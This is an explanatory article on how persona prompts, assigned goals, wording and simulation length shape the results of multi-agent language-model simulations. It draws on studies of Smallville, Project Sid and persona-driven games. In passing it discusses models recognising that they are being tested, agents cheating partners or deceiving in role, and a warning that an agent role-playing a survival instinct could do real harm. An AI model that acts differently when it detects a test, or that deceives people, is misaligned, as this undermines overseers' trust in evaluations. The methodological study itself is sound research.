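# Persona prompts, assigned goals and short horizons in multi-agent simulations of language models: what the results can show

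## What a multi-agent simulation is and what it is used to show

A multi-agent simulation of language models is a computer program in which several language models act as separate parties in a shared environment. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The program turns it into an *agent* by running it in a loop with instructions, a memory and a set of actions, such as walking to a shop, sending a message or casting a vote. Researchers have simulated towns, markets, games and crises this way, some to learn about human societies and others to learn about the models.

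Researchers simulated societies before language models existed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026; LLM stands for large language model) describes how they used to write every social tendency into the program by hand, including how an agent decides to cooperate, whom it talks to and what it remembers. With a language model, the researcher describes the situation in ordinary prose and the model supplies the behaviour. This is far more flexible but less transparent, because nobody can look up the line of code behind an act, as they could in a hand-written simulation, and the act may owe as much to the researcher's description as to the model.

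### One turn of one agent

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete account of a turn. Its small simulated town, Smallville, has 25 characters, including a pharmacy shopkeeper named John Lin. At 4:56 one simulated afternoon, John is home early from work and his son Eddy is out for a short walk nearby. The program assembles a prompt containing a paragraph on John's goals and disposition, the date and time, what John is doing, what he has just observed, and a summary of his memories of Eddy: that Eddy is his son, is composing a piece for a music class, and likes to walk in the garden while thinking about music. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how.

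The model outputs a suggestion that John ask about the composition. The program then uses a second prompt to generate his actual words. It treats John's opening line as an event Eddy observed and builds a matching prompt from Eddy's memories. It continues in this way until one of the two ends the conversation. As Park and colleagues point out, verbs such as "observe" and "decide" are shorthand here and do not imply human-like agency.

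John's full record is too long to fit into a prompt, so the program selects from it. It scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the program first stores the memory (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking someone out on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory's text is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to the range 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts the top-scoring memories into the prompt.

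Actions also change the simulated world. If an agent makes an espresso, the program switches the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee" and sends every agent within visual range a description of what is happening. That description enters their memories and may appear in their later prompts. Because one agent's output becomes part of another's input in this way, a small difference in one output can affect the whole group.

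Most simulations use prompts made from the same few parts. The *persona prompt* gives the model a name, a profession, a character and a biography. An *assigned goal* is an objective set by the experimenter. For example, Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Smallville's café, starts out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. The *scenario* is the situation, the rules, the available actions and the other parties. *Framing* is how the prompt describes a scenario whose rules and payoffs stay the same. The same game can be presented as a contest between rivals or as a joint venture. The prompt also includes memory, which grows as the simulation runs.

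In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the text supplied to its model. Their fifty agents had personas and memories but no assigned goal, and exchanged messages on three simulated social platforms. In the main experiment, all fifty ran on the same model, so they differed only in that text. When the researchers gave one agent another's persona prompt, its measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. Swapping the accumulated memories instead moved it slightly further.

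### From Smallville to simulations that last for days

Park and colleagues wanted believable characters that could populate a game or help a designer try out a social platform. They let the 25 agents interact for two game days. The number of agents who knew about Isabella's party rose from one to thirteen, and the number who knew that another character was running for mayor rose from one to eight. Five of the twelve agents Isabella invited came to the party. In a separate test, 100 human evaluators ranked the full design's interview answers as more believable than those of versions without some or all of the memory functions. Simulating two days in Smallville took several days and cost thousands of dollars.

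Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) moved the idea into the video game Minecraft and increased the number of agents, from ten to more than a thousand, although the largest runs overloaded the server and the analysis of culture and religion rests on a single run with 500. In one experiment, thirty agents with identical personalities and the shared goal of creating an efficient village sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards and other roles within twenty minutes. Scouts and strategists appeared when the goal was a martial society, and curators and collectors when it was an artistic one. The sorting came from the agents' interaction, since it failed when the researchers removed the module that let agents form impressions of one another, but which roles appeared depended on a sentence the researchers wrote. *Project Sid* also acknowledges that its agents cannot show how institutions such as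 democracy arise from scratch, because the underlying models have learned from human writing that describes them.

By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to duration. The Agentopia framework, which *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes and ports to a laptop, runs 100 agents through ten simulated years. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five parallel towns in a study that lasted 15 days of real time, though not every town's population survived to the end. The *horizon* of a simulation is how long it lasts, in rounds, simulated time or real time. It needs to be given with its unit because these measures can differ enormously. In *Project Sid*, for example, twelve Minecraft days took four hours of real time. The *end rule* is what the agents learn about when the simulation will stop. They may learn of a fixed final round, a deadline or a chance of stopping, or they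 may learn nothing.

Longer and larger simulations are expensive, which tempts researchers to do only one. A *run* is one complete simulation from start to finish. The sample size is the number of runs rather than the number of agents, because the 500 agents in a single run influence one another and so are not 500 independent observations. Alisch and colleagues started the same world ten times from identical conditions, for about 700 simulated hours in all, and found 32 of 37 world-level measures stable across the repetitions. Certain pairs of agents also became lasting correspondents more often than chance would predict. A *robustness check* is a stricter test, in which the researcher changes a detail that should not matter and sees whether the result still holds. With other models or other sets of personas, pairs no longer recurred more often than expected by chance, after allowing for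 some agents being more sociable than others.

### Simulating people and studying models

Akkil and colleagues want to know how models behave when they run for weeks, not whether a simulated shopkeeper resembles a real one. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) compare these two purposes in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*. When agents stand in for people, the researcher needs evidence that they respond as people do. If the models are themselves the subject, they don't have to resemble people, and a departure from human behaviour is as informative as a match. Stand-ins are attractive where experiments on real people would be costly, slow or ethically constrained, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) lists such settings. Researchers still dispute how far these stand-ins can be trusted.

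The same observation can be a defect when the goal is a lifelike simulation and a finding when the goal is to study the model. Smallville's residents, for example, were too polite. Mei Lin greeted her own husband formally, and Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event that did not suit her character. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. For someone studying the model, this tendency may be the most interesting thing in the paper, because the residents' biographies gave no reason for it.

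Simulations used to study people and simulations used to study the model differ most in how personas affect them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies, requires varied personas in simulations of people, since identical copies of one model tend to converge on a consensus that no human group would reach. In a study of the model, the same personas introduce a rival explanation for the results. If an agent with the biography of a ruthless trader cheats its partners, the model may be inclined to cheat, or it may be good at playing ruthless traders. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a test of classic psychological effects in language-model agents, found that a single persona sentence could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on which effect was tested.

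Some personas are still appropriate. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives the example of a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Making most agents selfish spoils a general study of the game but is right for studying how selfish individuals play it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a model under a fixed name and character has good reason to test it in that character. *Project Sid* set up 20 agents as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, with a strong motivation to convert others. This was a way to trace how a doctrine spreads, and it doesn't show whether the model itself tends to preach.

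### Propensity, construct validity and demand characteristics

Studies of the second kind usually aim to measure a *propensity*, which is how likely a model is to do something in a given situation, rather than whether it can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that can do this arithmetic and still takes the certain $10 has a propensity to avoid risk, not a missing capability. More of a capability is better, but a propensity can do harm by being too strong or too weak. In this example, a reckless model that goes for the $500 does worst on average.

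In a simulation, it is easy to confuse an agent's disposition with its ability to plan. Seven invited agents missed Isabella's party. When the researchers interviewed them, three cited a conflicting commitment, and the other four expressed interest but had not planned to come. Anyone using attendance to measure sociability would have recorded all seven as unsociable, although four of the absences look more like failures of planning.

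A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the thing it is named after. *Project Sid* counted an agent as a direct convert to Pastafarianism once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent who said "Pastafarian" while arguing against the religion would therefore count as a direct convert, and one who mentioned having pasta for dinner would count as an indirect convert. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total number of converts could not fall. The steady rise that *Project Sid* reports shows that talk of the religion spread, but not whether any agent's other behaviour changed.

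*Demand characteristics* are cues that show a subject which behaviour the experimenter expects. The term comes from research on people, who may work out what a study is testing and adjust to it. *The PIMMUR Principles* re-examined a language-model experiment on balance theory, which holds that relations within a group of three settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompts stated outright who was whose friend or enemy, and the models often named the theory in their reasoning before acting in line with it. A cue does not always change behaviour. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 human participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. A model's *evaluation awareness*, meaning its ability to tell that it is being tested or its stated belief that it is, therefore has to be measured separately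 from any effect on its behaviour.

### From what the agents did to what the model would do

In another *Project Sid* experiment, 25 agents lived under a constitution that set a tax of about 20% of their possessions, and on average they paid it. In a run where a vote lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, payments fell to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments held steady, whatever the agents with strong opinions on tax had argued. *Project Sid* concludes that its agents follow collective rules. It would take several further inferences to conclude that the underlying model would keep to the rules in *deployment*, that is, in real use with real users, tools and consequences.

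| Link | What has to be true | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents did X | The measure captures X, and X recurs in repeated runs | Poor measure, single run |
| The model did X, and not only the character | X survives a change of persona | Persona |
| X is a response to the situation | The same rules in other words give the same result | Wording |
| The model chose X | No instruction called for X | Goal |
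| X would persist | X holds over longer periods and without a known end | Horizon |
| X would happen outside a test | X does not depend on signs that this is an experiment | Recognition |
| The model would do X in deployment | The scenario resembles real use where it matters | Gap between scenario and use |

The tax result supports the first link well, because the main comparisons used four simulations per condition and the measure is close to the behavior of interest. The later links are harder to support. Each taxpayer had its own occupation, character and goals, so the result may depend on the personas. The agents also received a signal to deposit their taxes at every collection, so they may have paid because they were following instructions, which would break the link that concerns goals. The experiment lasted twenty minutes and covered ten tax collections.

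The outcome of a simulation cannot show whether it depended on the wording of the prompts or whether the models recognized what the simulation was for. When Ye and colleagues changed the layout of a persona but kept its meaning, the rate of cooperation in a simple game shifted by 76 percentage points in one model and by one point in another. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from the studies in its audit, and they correctly identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases. The purpose would probably be easy to guess in a simulated village with a constitution, a vote and three agents campaigning for or against taxes.

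If a link in the chain is broken, the simulation gives no reason to believe either that the model would ignore rules in deployment or that it would follow them. The first link is enough to show that some arrangement of prompts leads a model to do X, which can be useful to a developer who wants to know what a model might do under a hostile or careless operator. Claims about the model in general need the other links too.

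These pitfalls usually occur together. An instruction such as "you are a ruthless trader and must finish first" sets both a persona and a goal, and may also reveal what the experimenter hopes to see. If the agent then cheats, comparing it with an agent that wasn't given the instruction can show that the instruction mattered, but not which part. To separate the effects of the persona and the goal, the experimenter also needs to test a prompt with only the ruthless trader persona and another with only the order to finish first.

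## What a persona prompt changes

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next based on the text so far, including the persona prompt. If the prompt describes the speaker as a ruthless trader, the model becomes more likely to produce the words such a trader would use. Because an agent acts by producing text, it also becomes more likely to make the deals such a trader would make. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, so the same model can play a nurse in the next run, or both the trader and the nurse in the same run.

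### Whose act is it?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a general account of dialogue agents using two metaphors. The simpler one is an agent playing a single character, and the more careful one is a "superposition of simulacra", meaning that many possible characters fit the conversation so far and the model has not settled on one. A prompt that says only "you are a trader" fits both honest and dishonest traders. Once the agent's first message contains a lie, the dishonest ones fit better, and further lies become more likely. This would be one way for two runs with the same prompt to end very differently.

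The role-play account lets researchers describe an agent as deceiving or knowing itself without crediting the model with human deceit or self-knowledge. On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan calls the temptation to anthropomorphise these systems "almost overwhelming" and recommends the role-play account to keep the everyday words while avoiding the philosophical mistake.

When a model told to play a ruthless trader cheats, a single transcript can't show whether the model itself is inclined to cheat or is only playing the character. Changing the character helps to separate these explanations. If the model also cheats as a scrupulous accountant, the ruthless persona can't be the explanation. The case is less clear when the prompt mentions a trader but says nothing about honesty. If the trader then cheats, the dishonesty came from the model's training, although the experimenter chose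 the role.

One reply is that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a deployed model also plays a character that somebody assigned to it. A fraud costs its victim the same amount whether or not the fraudster is playing a character. Glessmer (2025) quotes a warning from Shanahan and colleagues that an agent role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. Glessmer adds that the danger grows when agents have access to social media, calendars or banking information.

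This is a good reply, but it applies only to characters that deployed models will play. From a simulation with a ruthless trader, a bank can learn something about a product whose prompt asks for ruthless trading, or about what a malicious customer could get by asking for it. The bank can learn much less about how the same model would answer questions under a bland company name.

### Roles against payoffs

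*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) sets personas against material incentives. Its game has four agents: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or doesn't, the activist campaigns or waits, and the citizen buys cheap goods or green ones. A payoff table lists what each agent gets from each of the 16 possible outcomes.

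The analysis uses the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, everyone making the green choice is an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is everyone making the opposite choice, which the paper calls the Tragedy of the Commons. In one of these, a trade embargo has cut off the parts for clean production and raised the profits from polluting to seven times their usual level.

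The experiment varied two things. Agents either received a short biography with motives or were simply numbered players, and they either saw the payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, playing each scenario five times per condition. With the payoff table in view, the groups reached an equilibrium this often:

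| Model | Tragedy scenarios, with personas | Tragedy scenarios, without | Green scenarios, with personas | Green scenarios, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 153 of 205 | 34 of 205 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 39 of 60 | 200 of 205 | 108 of 205 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 204 of 205 | 191 of 205 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 185 of 205 | 103 of 205 |

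In the tragedy scenarios, personas made a large difference for the two Qwen models, but only when the payoffs were visible. When the payoffs were hidden, Qwen2.5-7B reached the equilibrium in 4 of 60 games with personas and 4 without, and the other three models never reached it. The personas still affected the agents' choices, since the all-green outcome was more common with personas than without in every model. For Mistral-7B, it occurred in 35 games with personas and 13 without.

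The personas determined the outcome for the group in these games, but the zeros in the first column do not mean that every agent ignored its payoffs. The tragedy equilibrium requires all four agents to make the selfish choice, so one activist who campaigns, as the role suggests, is enough to prevent it. In an example that Manoranjan and Gaikwad print, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a full persona cited payoffs of 15 and 14 for polluting, and polluted. These groups never reached the all-green outcome either. Each ended with some agents making the selfish choice and others not.

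The last two columns show that, without personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in 90% of the tragedy games but only 17% of the green ones. An agent that simply followed its payoffs should do well in both, so removing the persona did not produce a payoff maximiser. The wording of the control prompt may partly explain the gap. It told each agent that it was "a player in a strategic game" and should choose on the basis of the payoff information. This wording assigns its own role and goal, and it may lead the model to pick the selfish move from textbook dilemmas. The experiment has no arm that could test this.

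### Removing a persona layer by layer

A persona usually contains many statements, so comparing agents that have a full persona with agents that have none can't show which statements made a difference. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, removed statements in stages. They simulated a network resembling Twitter with 500 agents, running on OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, for 5,000 steps, and repeated each version ten times. They based the personas on answers to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. A typical persona gives an age, an education, a job and some hobbies, then a vote ("You voted for Joe Biden in 2020"), a party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and lists of the people and institutions the agent loves and hates.

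At each step an agent reads ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five that an algorithm picks, weighted toward the opposing party. It can repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposts, it reads the author's public biography and decides whether to follow that author. Michailidis and Santos measured segregation with the E-I index, which is (E − I) / (E + I), where E is the number of links between the parties and I is the number within them. A value of −1 means nobody follows anyone from the other party.

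Removing the love and hate lists, then the party, and then the vote from the public biographies alone did not significantly change the network at any step. Removing the lists and the party from the agents' own persona prompts as well significantly increased links between the parties, and removing the vote increased them further. Strong partisans also lost most of their advantage in reposts. The agents still had politics to act on, because they kept their liberal or conservative leanings and their views on which problems matter most.

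The two stages together suggest that the segregation came more from what each agent was told about itself than from what it could read about others. The evidence is incomplete because no version removed the private persona but kept the public biographies. A comparison with real people supports the same conclusion. Michailidis and Santos cite data in which 20% to 33% of partisan following on Twitter crosses party lines, whereas almost none did among agents with full personas. A person who tells a survey that they hate the other party's leader may still follow a cousin who voted for him, but the agents treated the survey answer as an instruction.

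### Personas that made little difference

An older experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), found the reverse. It compared 107 national security experts in 21 teams with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both groups played a two-move wargame about a US-China confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, with 21 possible actions. Within statistical error, the GPT-3.5 teams chose 13 of the actions as often as the experts did, and the GPT-4 teams did so for 8.

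The researchers then varied the simulated players' mix of ages, genders and professional backgrounds and found no significant effect on any action in either model. They also found no significant difference in either move when they described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", or every member as an "aggressive sociopath".

The models did respond to some changes in their prompts. When the briefing included the president's priorities, such as protecting American service members, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 chose two of the hold-fire options less often. Asking for a longer discussion among the players made the chosen actions more aggressive. In these discussions, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement.

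The result probably depends a great deal on the fact that a single model received the list of players and wrote the whole team's discussion and decision. No agent had a prompt telling it that it was a pacifist. Lamparth and colleagues left open whether models that each played one individual would behave differently. Both models are also several generations old, so the result is better read as a warning that a persona may have no effect than as a measurement of current systems.

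Using separate agents doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave each agent its own profile and tested whether its conversation was consistent with what it had said about itself. They first asked each agent, alone, how strongly it favoured one side of a topic and how open it was to persuasion. Topics ranged from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. They then had the agents talk in pairs, and another language model scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

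In the results for Gemma-3-12B, the broad pattern looked human. Agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with identical preferences to 1.90 between complete opposites. Finer comparisons went wrong:

- Prompting both agents to hold a firm stance should drive opponents further apart, but it raised their agreement by 0.20 points.
- Two agents who both liked something scored 4.8, whereas two who both disliked it scored only 2.6.
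- Among complete opposites, the least open pairs agreed the most.

Of nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters, five passed the basic test on preferences and seven passed the basic test on openness. No more than one model passed any of the four finer tests. Some of the gap between shared liking and shared dislike could come from the scoring, if the judging model mistook two speakers' shared rejection of a product for rejection of each other's views. The result for firm stances is harder to dismiss, and it matters for any simulation of conflict because writing "hold your ground" into two personas may make them agree more.

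### How long a persona lasts

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persona stays the same between conversations and over the course of one. The personas had high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), chosen because clinicians have a standard questionnaire for it, with one form for the patient and one for an observer. The study used seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent described a working day and filled in the patient's form, and three language models that had not seen the persona filled in the observer's form. On a sample of 20 descriptions, these three models' ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

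The personas were very stable between conversations. Across 3,473 descriptions, the assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in the agents' self-reports and about 90% in the observers' ratings. The choice of model made little difference to either.

In 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, the highly affected personas rated themselves at about 28 out of 36 both near the beginning and at the end, but observers' ratings of them fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The fall ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT 5.1. An agent can answer a questionnaire from the persona in its prompt, so a steady self-report is weak evidence that the persona still governs its other behavior.

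Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues noted that the observers had rated the whole conversation up to each point, so its length might have affected their ratings. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, avoided this problem by having judges rate only the latest four turns each time. It used 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about school. With no intervention, the average score dropped from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54, and the models had lost most of the character by the fourteenth reply.

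The team tried several remedies, each of which added a message before some of the agent's replies:

| Remedy | Average score at the end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder to stay in character | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| Full persona text again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| New instruction naming the behaviour that had faded | 18.9 | 87% |

Intervening only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The success of the best remedy also shows that the student still had chances to display symptoms in later turns, so a change of subject can't explain the whole decline. But if a monitor keeps telling an agent which behaviour to show, a researcher can hardly count that behaviour as a finding.

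These results come from one kind of persona in friendly conversation and may not hold in simulated towns. The student's persona was at the top of a growing transcript, whereas the Smallville program built a new prompt for each decision and included a summary of the character, which may reduce such drift. Even then, the swaps by Alisch and colleagues showed that accumulated memories compete with the persona. For a simulation that lasts for days, readers need to know how often the persona text enters the prompt and whether anyone measured the characters again near the end.

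### Many personas, few characters

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chameleon's Limit* that using many different personas doesn't produce equally many different characters. This weakens the inference that a behaviour seen in a thousand personas belongs to the model rather than to any one character, because that inference requires the characters to differ.

They wrote 1,144 personas, each combining 26 attributes such as age, country, politics, occupation and hobbies. Eight models, mostly open ones of 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in character. The researchers treated each set of answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions and compared the cloud of points with one from 2,058 Americans who had taken the same questionnaire. They used three measures:

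- *Coverage* asks how much of the human cloud the personas reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each human point, wide enough to take in a set number of that person's nearest neighbours, and count the share of spheres that contain at least one persona. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.80.
- *Uniformity* asks whether the points clump. A value near 0.5 means a natural scatter and a value near 1 means tight clusters. The humans scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91.
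- *Complexity* estimates in how many independent directions neighbouring points differ. It came to 14.4 for the humans and between 4.6 and 7.3 for those same seven models.

The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial model for role-play, scored very well on the last two measures but had the lowest coverage. Its personas varied widely, but in ways that people don't. In the most collapsed model, CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers fine-tuned on literary characters, 84% of answers were the neutral "3". Coverage and complexity barely improved as the number of personas rose from 50 to 1,100.

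Models that followed their personas well had a different fault. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap, in standard deviations, between personas assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low level. Human groups usually differ on these traits by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. Every model that reliably ranked its personas in the assigned order produced a gap of more than 6, and Qwen3-32B's was 13.7. Its introverts and extraverts were caricatures, like the partisans on the simulated Twitter.

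When models answered 131 moral questions as the same detailed personas, the assigned ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. On 17 of the questions, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. When the personas introduced themselves in free text, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 23% their social class.

The study included no general-purpose frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so how far the collapse extends to them is unknown. The larger Qwen3 models exaggerated traits more than the smallest one did, which gives no reason to expect that size alone will prevent the collapse. For now, finding a behaviour in all fifty of a simulation's personas is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fifty may amount to only a few distinct characters. Checking this requires measuring how much the personas differ.

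### When personas override incentives and when they barely matter

Giving agents a biography kept groups of them from reaching an equilibrium implied by the payoff table, but giving every member of a team a pacifist persona made no difference in a wargame. Several differences between the experiments together explain most of the conflict between these results.

Persona prompts had the largest effects when they addressed the agent as the character and described something directly relevant to the choice. "You love Democrats" is relevant to whom to follow, and a description of ADHD is relevant to an ADHD questionnaire. In the wargame, the pacifists were characters in a scene the model was writing, and the briefing gave much stronger guidance about what to do. A persona attribute also has less effect when other influences compete with it. Political ideology was one of 26 attributes in the moral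 test and explained almost nothing, whereas party loyalty appeared in several sentences of a short biography in the simulated network. In conversation, the tendency to agree competes with the assigned stance, and the persona fades as the transcript grows.

A persona can override incentives only when the agents can see them. With the payoffs hidden, personas made the all-green outcome more common in the tragedy scenarios, but the groups rarely reached equilibrium even without personas, so personas had little room to lower that rate. The choice of model also matters, since the equilibrium rates of Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed across conditions.

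This explanation combines results from experiments that used different models and tasks. Nobody has yet used the same game and varied only whether the model plays the pacifist or writes about him. Until someone does, a researcher can't infer from the literature that a given persona is harmless. Researchers have to test the persona on the outcome that their simulation reports, because the same text can largely determine questionnaire answers without changing a moral judgement. They also need to test its layout, since Ye and colleagues found that reformatting alone shifted cooperation.

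### What a no-persona control can isolate

One way to test what a persona changes is to run the simulation again without it, keeping everything else in the prompt the same. This is hard to do when the same text assigns both a persona and a task. For example, a prompt that makes one agent a guard and another a prisoner also gives them orders, so deleting it removes the orders along with the identities.

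In a control run without a persona prompt, the model still plays a character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to speak as, so the control can't show how the model behaves without one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) links this character to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model's position along this direction tracks how far it is behaving as the Assistant. Deliberate prompting can move it away from the Assistant end, and so can some ordinary conversations. The control in a long simulation may therefore drift just as the personas do.

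The control arm in the ADHD experiments shows how odd this default character can be. With no persona, the models rated their own symptoms at 14.7 out of 36, not far below the 18.5 for moderately affected personas. Observers who read the models' descriptions of a working day rated the same models' symptoms at only 2.2. Compared with this control, the high-ADHD persona raised scores by about 14 points in the self-reports and about 18 in the observer ratings.

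Using a base model, which has had no assistant training, doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues considered base models but excluded them because they can't reliably follow a persona instruction, and a failure to play the part would look the same as a lack of variety.

A no-persona arm compares the assigned character with the model's default one, which is useful in practice when people will use the default assistant. When a company deploys the model with a custom name and personality, the company's prompt is the better comparison. A claim about the model across roles needs several contrasting personas and evidence that they behaved differently. If the model cheats its partners as a scrupulous accountant, as the company's shopping assistant and with no persona, then a ruthless trader's biography is no longer a plausible explanation for its cheating in that role.

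## Wording and format that change the result

Changing a character description from a paragraph to a list sometimes changes the result more than a new character would, although the format should not affect what an agent does. The 76-point shift in cooperation mentioned earlier came from a change of this kind. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended that experiment in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* and printed the prompts, so readers can check how similar the texts were.

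### One persona in three layouts

The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who always cooperate end with 30 points each, while two who always defect end with 10 each. The agents know there are ten rounds, which can by itself encourage defection near the end.

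The researchers gave every agent the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, written as a short paragraph, a bullet list or a labelled table. They ran each version 30 times with two copies of the same model playing each other, and 30 times against each of four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, and one that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. If the software could not read a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection.

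When two copies played each other, the layout changed the cooperation rate by this many percentage points:

| Model | From prose to bullets | From prose to table | From bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written in prose and in 23.0% when it was written as a bullet list. Researchers who tested only one format would have concluded either that the model almost always cooperates or that it mostly defects.

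No simple rule, such as "lists make models selfish", fits all four rows. The table format left GPT-5.2 as cooperative as prose did, but in Gemini it had the same effect as bullets. DeepSeek's cooperation barely changed between prose and bullets but fell by nearly eight points with the table format. A researcher who tries only one alternative layout on one model can easily miss the layout that changes the result.

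### Do the three texts mean the same?

The case against the experiment would be that the texts differ in meaning as well as layout. Side by side, they read as follows:

| Prose | Bullet list | Label in the table, which repeats the bullet's words |
|---|---|---|
| "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
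| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "You are a strategic participant", "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

The prose and bulleted versions differ slightly. The paragraph describes who the model is and mentions competitiveness in a subordinate clause at the end. The list drops "You are" and gives four commands of equal rank, one of which is to stay competitive. A literal reader could take the list as a slightly stronger push to beat the opponent.

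The difference in results between bullets and table is harder to attribute to meaning, because the four commands are the same word for word. Only the layout and the labels differ, yet cooperation differed by 74 points in GPT-5.2 and 63 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The label "Style" may make competitiveness sound like a manner of acting, and "Goal" may single out the long-term payoff. This difference is real but very small, and few researchers would think to report it. The texts are nearly equivalent, and the models' responses differed far more than the meanings did.

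### Framing and the display of memory

Ye and colleagues also described the game in three ways, keeping the prose persona and the same payoffs. The neutral version used the textbook name and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The moralised version offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The risk version called cooperation safer but vulnerable, and defection riskier but potentially more rewarding.

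In GPT-5.2, the moralised version raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the neutral one, and the risk version made no statistically clear difference. Cooperation changed less in the other models, and not always in the same direction. The moralised version raised it by 2.2 points in DeepSeek. In Gemini, cooperation was 9 points lower with the moralised version, but that difference could be due to chance.

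These texts are less equivalent than the personas. "Exploit" implies disapproval of an act that "defect" describes neutrally. The risk version is arguably misleading, since the worst outcome is 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is riskier only in that its two payoffs are further apart, or that it may provoke retaliation later.

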